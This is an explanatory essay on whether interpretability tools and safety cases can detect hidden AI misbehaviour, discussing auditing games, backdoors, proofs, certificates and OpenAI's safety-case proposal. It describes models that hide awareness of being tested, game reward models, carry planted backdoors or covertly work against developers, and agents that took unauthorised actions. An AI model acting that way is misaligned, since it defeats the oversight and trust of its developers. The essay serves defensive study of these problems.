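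In the blackmail test, the verbaliser detected awareness of being tested less often than reading the model's output did. The output ran to thousands of tokens, and the sample of 50 often missed the part that expressed suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a probe, or asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, might also work. A deceptive model could lie in its answer, but asking takes almost no effort, and a fair comparison of the three methods would be useful.

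The Jacobian lens produced more direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behavior. In some tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding activations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. Here inspection improved a black-box test by letting the researchers remove something that had made the model look safer. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to score well with reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. The researchers knew what they had planted in both models, so these results are weaker evidence of what an auditor would find.

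Probes are still the only one of these tools that needs little enough compute to run all the time. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about the activations at a single token, so a developer can't run it on everything a model reads and writes. Sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic also used on Opus 4.6, produce a separate list of features for every token, which is unwieldy for long transcripts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to shorten this output by averaging over each turn of a conversation.

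### Hendrycks's case against the quest

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field has been pursuing the wrong goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a living organism, whose behaviour people can't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A description short enough for a person to understand would leave out most of what a huge model has learned. They added that about a decade of research had produced many promising methods but few useful results, and cited Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders as an example.

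Hendrycks still recommended looking inside networks, but from the top down, by studying how patterns across many neurons represent concepts like honesty without first explaining the individual parts.

One reply is that a partial explanation can be useful. Anthropic's researchers corrected their view of the Russian answers without understanding the rest of Opus 4.6. Another reply is that networks may be less tangled than Hendrycks thought. Cammarata's work on neurons supports this, and the Dallas example shows that at least some behaviour consists of steps a person can follow and test.

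The tools that have worked best are closer to Hendrycks's recommendation than to the original aim of reverse-engineering. Probes and verbalisers read a whole layer's activations at once and don't explain how the network computed them. Attribution graphs do try to explain this, but so far researchers have used them mainly to check a suspicion about a single answer. Hendrycks seems to have been right about which methods would be useful soon. His stronger claim, that the detailed approach can't succeed, remains unproven. Progress has been slow for a few years, but that isn't good evidence for his claim, because the budgets were much smaller than those for building models.

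### Nanda's case for one layer among several

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from May 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued more narrowly that interpretability would not reliably catch a model that deceives its testers, although many people had hoped it would be the one method that could. He expected its tools to stay imperfect, with errors and omissions that are hard to measure, and a model may change under pressure from a monitor. He didn't expect black-box methods to be highly reliable either, so he wanted developers to combine several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

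Combining methods helps most when they fail on different cases. If one method misses 40% of flaws and another misses 70%, together they miss 28% when their failures are independent. If the second catches only flaws that the first also catches, they still miss 40%. A weak white-box tool can therefore be worth having, but only if it finds flaws that conversation with the model doesn't reveal.

AuditBench gives mixed evidence on this. White-box tools found some behaviours that conversation alone missed, but in the AI regulation example, the better black-box tools found the behaviour too. The tests for whether a model silently suspects it is being tested support Nanda more strongly, because an unstated suspicion does not appear in the model's text.

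The verbaliser and the Jacobian lens, which both appeared a year after Nanda's article, improve on the early tools he was judging. But neither is close to reliable, and the verbaliser invents details, which is the kind of error that concerned him. Barez and colleagues, whose senior advisers include Bengio, also write in late 2026 that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

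### Can interpretability find most problems by 2027?

Amodei's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This could mean that audits find more than half of a model's serious problems, each at least nine times out of ten. The auditing games come closest to measuring this, though he did not define the goal in those terms. With the verbaliser's help, an agent won one game 12 to 15% of the time. On AuditBench, white-box tools improved results only for the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate to just 46.9%.

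Human experts with enough time would probably do better than these agents, as the three winning teams did in 2025. Better agents should also make better use of the evidence the tools already produce. But the winning teams had the training data, and finding a few planted flaws would still fall far short of detecting most of the problems in a frontier model. Anthropic will probably miss the goal if it has to rely on interpretability alone to detect problems.

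A weaker version looks achievable by 2027, with developers routinely using internal inspection to explain strange behaviour, find out whether a model recognises a test, and decide where to search next. Anthropic was already doing all of this in 2026. Developers would still discover most problems by testing the model's behaviour and searching its training data.

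## What would an explanation need in order to show that a behaviour is absent?

Anthropic's researchers needed only one good clue to find out why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. The clue led them to the faulty training examples, and they could ignore the rest of the model. But showing that a model has no hidden behaviour requires accounting for every part of it, because the behaviour could be in any part left out. In the backdoored version of the three-unit network, for example, a correct account of h1 and h2 explains every ordinary output but misses the backdoor in h3.

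### Five requirements

An explanation good enough to rule out a behaviour would need at least these properties:

| Property | What goes wrong without it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation describes something the network doesn't compute | Change the part in question and compare the result with the prediction |
| Completeness | The behaviour is in the part left out | Put the explanation's version of the activations into the network and see how much performance drops |
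| Coverage of rare inputs | The behaviour appears only on inputs nobody examined | Search for failures on purpose, or prove something about a whole range of inputs |
| Stability | Further training introduces the behaviour | Repeat the other measurements on each new version |
| Affordable cost | Nobody carries out the check | Count the computation per model or per token |

Researchers often test faithfulness, for instance by replacing the features for Texas with those for California. Completeness is harder to achieve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with approximations from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power. So the dictionary left out much of what made GPT-4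 better than considerably weaker models.

Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that much of what a dictionary leaves out can be predicted from the activations, which suggests that the dictionary systematically misses some of their structure. Researchers who draw diagrams of a model's computation sometimes add "error nodes" that stand for everything the dictionary missed, so that the totals in the diagram match those in the model. This does little harm if the diagram is only meant to provide a clue, but an auditor who wants to rule out a behaviour would have to explain the error nodes too. A larger dictionary leaves out less but takes more compute to train, and in the extreme case it has one entry for every example and explains nothing.

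An explanation can have a very good completeness score and still miss a rare behaviour, because the loss is an average. If it misses a behaviour that adds 10 to the loss on one token in a million, an average loss of 2 rises by only 0.0005%.

Testing has a similar limit. If a behaviour never appears in three million randomly chosen tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about one case in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still produce it about a thousand times a day. Ruling it out entirely requires an argument that covers all possible inputs.

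### A proof for a range of inputs

A certificate is a proof that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a stated range. The simplest way to produce one, called interval bounds, is to work out the lowest and highest value each unit can take, layer by layer.

Take the three-unit network, and suppose x1 lies between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.1. Their sum then lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the ranges are:

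h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2): from 0.9 to 1.1

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1): from 0 to 0.1

y = h1 − 2·h2: from 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to 1.1 − 0 = 1.1

This proves that the output stays between 0.7 and 1.1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, without testing any of them. But the limits are too wide. The output could reach 0.7 only if the sum were 0.9 for h1 and 1.1 for h2, which is impossible because both units use the same sum.

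If s is that sum, then h2 is zero and the output is s whenever s is at most 1. Above that, the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. So as s increases, the output rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and then falls back to 0.9, and its true range is 0.9 to 1.0. Only the second method can prove that the output never exceeds 1, and it differs from the first only in using a fact about how the network works.

The certificate guarantees nothing about inputs outside the range it covers. In the backdoored network, h3 = ReLU(x1 − 1) is zero whenever x1 is at most 1, so the same certificate holds for that network too. If we extend the range of x1 to 1.1, the original network's output still never exceeds 1, but the backdoored one reaches 2 when x1 is 1.1 and x2 is 0. Trying to prove the bound over a range that includes the trigger would therefore expose the backdoor, but the person writing the proof has to choose such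 a range without knowing what the trigger is.

### Compact proofs

In a real network, interval bounds loosen quickly because every layer adds more impossible combinations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a trained network would help. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so all of them can be tried, and the models got 99.92% right on average.

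The team looked inside the model and found that it uses a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The team used this account to build 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. For the parts the account doesn't explain, the proofs assume the values that would lower accuracy the most.

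| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account of the model | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof checks only inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This is enough because, for these models, a mixture of several smaller numbers never does more harm than the worst of them alone. The proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and its result is less than five percentage points lower.

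The last two rows show the same thing as h1 and h2. When two parts of a model depended on the same variable, the cruder proof let that variable take a different value in each part. Requiring the same value in both parts doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same kind across models. One group of proofs assumed that attention depends only on the size of each number. The more closely a model fit this assumption, the higher the accuracy they could prove for it. This makes a proof a demanding test of faithfulness, because a plausible but wrong explanation can't produce a good bound from a short proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism on accuracy and simplicity, and cites two papers that develop it further, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and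 Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Nobody seems to have managed such a proof for a full language model.

The proofs were also stable in one sense. The team developed its account on one model and confirmed that it held for all 151, and the accuracy proven by the second method varied by only about one percentage point across the models. A developer who retrains a model would have to run the proof again on the new weights but might not have to invent a new one. That depends on the new model solving the task in the same way, which is much more likely for finding the largest of four numbers than for writing code.

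Proving a minimum accuracy does not show that a behaviour is absent. If a proof guarantees 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on almost 790,000 of the possible inputs, and an attacker needs only one. The method can in principle handle any property that can be expressed as a score, including "never gives this answer". But proving that property would require a perfect bound, and the bounds from proofs that took little compute were far from perfect even on this simple task.

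### Small errors that add up

The team considered the part of a network that looks like noise the most worrying obstacle. Their account of attention was nearly exact for the combined effect of three matrices. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the three small errors combined in the worst possible way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

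The problem gets worse with depth. If each layer could enlarge an error by 10%, the error could grow by a factor of almost 14,000 over 100 layers. In practice most of these errors probably cancel, as random changes to an image do, but using that in a proof requires knowing why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that a person could understand.

One proposal is to settle for guarantees that assume the unexplained parts behave typically. That seems reasonable for accidental flaws, but it is much less reassuring against an attacker, who could make those parts behave atypically on one particular input.

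### Certificates without understanding

Some certificates need no explanation of the network at all. Randomised smoothing, the most widely used method for large image networks, needs only black-box access:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each.
2. Run the network on every copy and take the most common answer.
3. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower limit p on the probability of that answer.
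4. If p is above one half, no change to the picture shorter than R can alter the most common answer, where

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the picture. The method works because a small change to the picture barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much.

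The certified changes are small. Suppose the picture has 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 1, and the noise has a strength of 0.5. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, R is about 1.9 at 99.9% confidence. That covers an attack that changes every colour value by 0.49% of its range, or one that turns a single pixel from black to white. Turning two pixels from black to white is a change of length 2.4, which is outside the guarantee. The noodles and baseballs that fooled image networks in OpenAI's experiments are outside it too. Stronger noise gives a larger R but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

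With 1,000 copies that all agree, R would be about 1.2, so a hundred times as much computation increases it by only about 55%. *RRISE* (2026) describes a way to avoid most of this computation by training a second network to predict the vote's result in one pass. But the predictions need calibrating on examples, so the guarantee is less secure for pictures unlike those examples.

Another approach is to build the network so that its outputs can't change faster than its input. If each class's score changes by at most the length of the change to the picture, and the winning class leads by 1.0, then no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the answer. The check takes one pass through the network and involves no randomness. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with a billion parameters. It also argues that smoothing's error rate, up to about 0.1% of certificates, is too high for security-critical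 uses. An owner has more reason to worry that attackers will make larger changes than the certificates cover.

By 2026, size alone no longer prevents certification, at least for image classifiers built or run in a suitable way. But *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that most methods that construct a proof from an ordinary network's calculations can handle only networks much smaller than those in practical use. For language models, the larger difficulty is that a jailbreak can be any text, so a certificate that covers every prompt close to a harmless one doesn't rule out jailbreaks that are further away.

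### What would the proof be about?

The task in the compact proofs can be specified in one line, as outputting the largest of the four numbers. Nobody has written a comparable specification of "harmless". The same instructions for growing a bacterium could help a student or a terrorist, and whether a piece of code is an attack depends on who owns the computer it runs on.

A developer could define the behaviour with a classifier and try to prove that a model never produces text the classifier would flag. But if the classifier fails to recognise some dangerous instructions, the proof would not rule out the model writing them. Narrower properties, such as "never sends this file outside the company", are easier to state, and ordinary software can often enforce them without any proof about the model.

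For the few simple kinds of network covered by the theorem on undetectable backdoors described earlier, even an honest developer has no practical way to prove from the weights alone that a clean network has no backdoor. Suppose an efficient procedure could usually produce such a proof from a clean network's weights. It could never produce a valid proof for a network with a backdoor, so anyone could tell the two apart by checking whether the procedure produced a valid proof, which the theorem rules out. An honest developer would have to offer other evidence, such as a verifiable record of the training.

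### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries usually write a safety case instead of proving that a disaster is impossible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developers of the most capable models, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" means that the risk isn't unacceptable, so the argument can succeed without showing that any behaviour is completely absent.

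A safety case for an AI model can argue that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Capability tests support the first argument, and containment and monitoring support the second. Explanations of the model's internals matter most for the third, because a model may behave well only while it is being watched.

Anthropic sketched parts of such arguments in 2024 for an imagined model that had set off its warnings. In this scenario, the developers can't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, do badly in tests on purpose, or undermine the systems that monitor it. Reassuring test results are then weak evidence, so the developers must either know what the model is doing internally or have safeguards that would work even if it were hostile.

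### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each new level of ability.

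The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal with three technical parts. First, developers should check the training data, avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether models recognise tests. Second, they should contain models in isolated environments, attack those environments themselves to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter. Third, they should monitor models live, with a system that can automatically pause a run.

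卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone from another team must write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. The reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must carry out its plan for pausing the affected runs.

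These rules sensibly allow for a safety argument being wrong or going out of date, but they don't make the argument complete. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the proposal but doubted that the whole of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was also uneasy about its tendency to enumerate risks. A list of risks, like a dictionary of features, may leave out what matters.

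### What internal explanations contribute

OpenAI does monitor its models' internal activations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations at every token a model writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which then examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. The system adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. But the classifiers detect the kinds of activity they were trained to recognise, so the lack of a warning doesn't show that other kinds are absent.

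Explanations are also useful after something has gone wrong. Under the guidelines, researchers should find the cause of serious misbehaviour by experiment, for instance by removing a suspected influence and checking whether the behaviour still develops. This is easier than showing that a behaviour is absent, because the behaviour has already appeared, so researchers know what to explain.

Outside assessors may add more. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for assessments that it says will complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers. It will assess four claims:

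- Training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't provoke such behaviour.
- The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is working against its developer. If the tests and monitors would expose nine out of ten such models, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1%. If they would expose only three out of ten, the chance is still about 7%. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra showed that a model's written reasoning can become less informative, so the fourth claim needs other support. Reading activations could provide that support, but the audits in the previous section suggest that current tools are far from detecting nine out of ten.

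For now, the argument that a model is safe has to depend mostly on containment and monitoring. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during the research phase. It therefore relies heavily on the isolation it tightened before resuming training in October.

Containment also needs evidence, and its record is mixed. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But engineers can test a barrier by attacking it and repair the holes they find. They can also describe what a barrier should do, such as "no connection to the internet", far more exactly than they can describe harmlessness.

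The September guidelines cover only training. A programming assistant on a customer's computer needs to read files, run programs and often use the internet, so its developer can't isolate it in the same way. OpenAI says alignment and controls on the wider system become more important once a model is in use. The developer then has to rely more on the claim that the model won't try to do harm, the claim today's explanations support least well.
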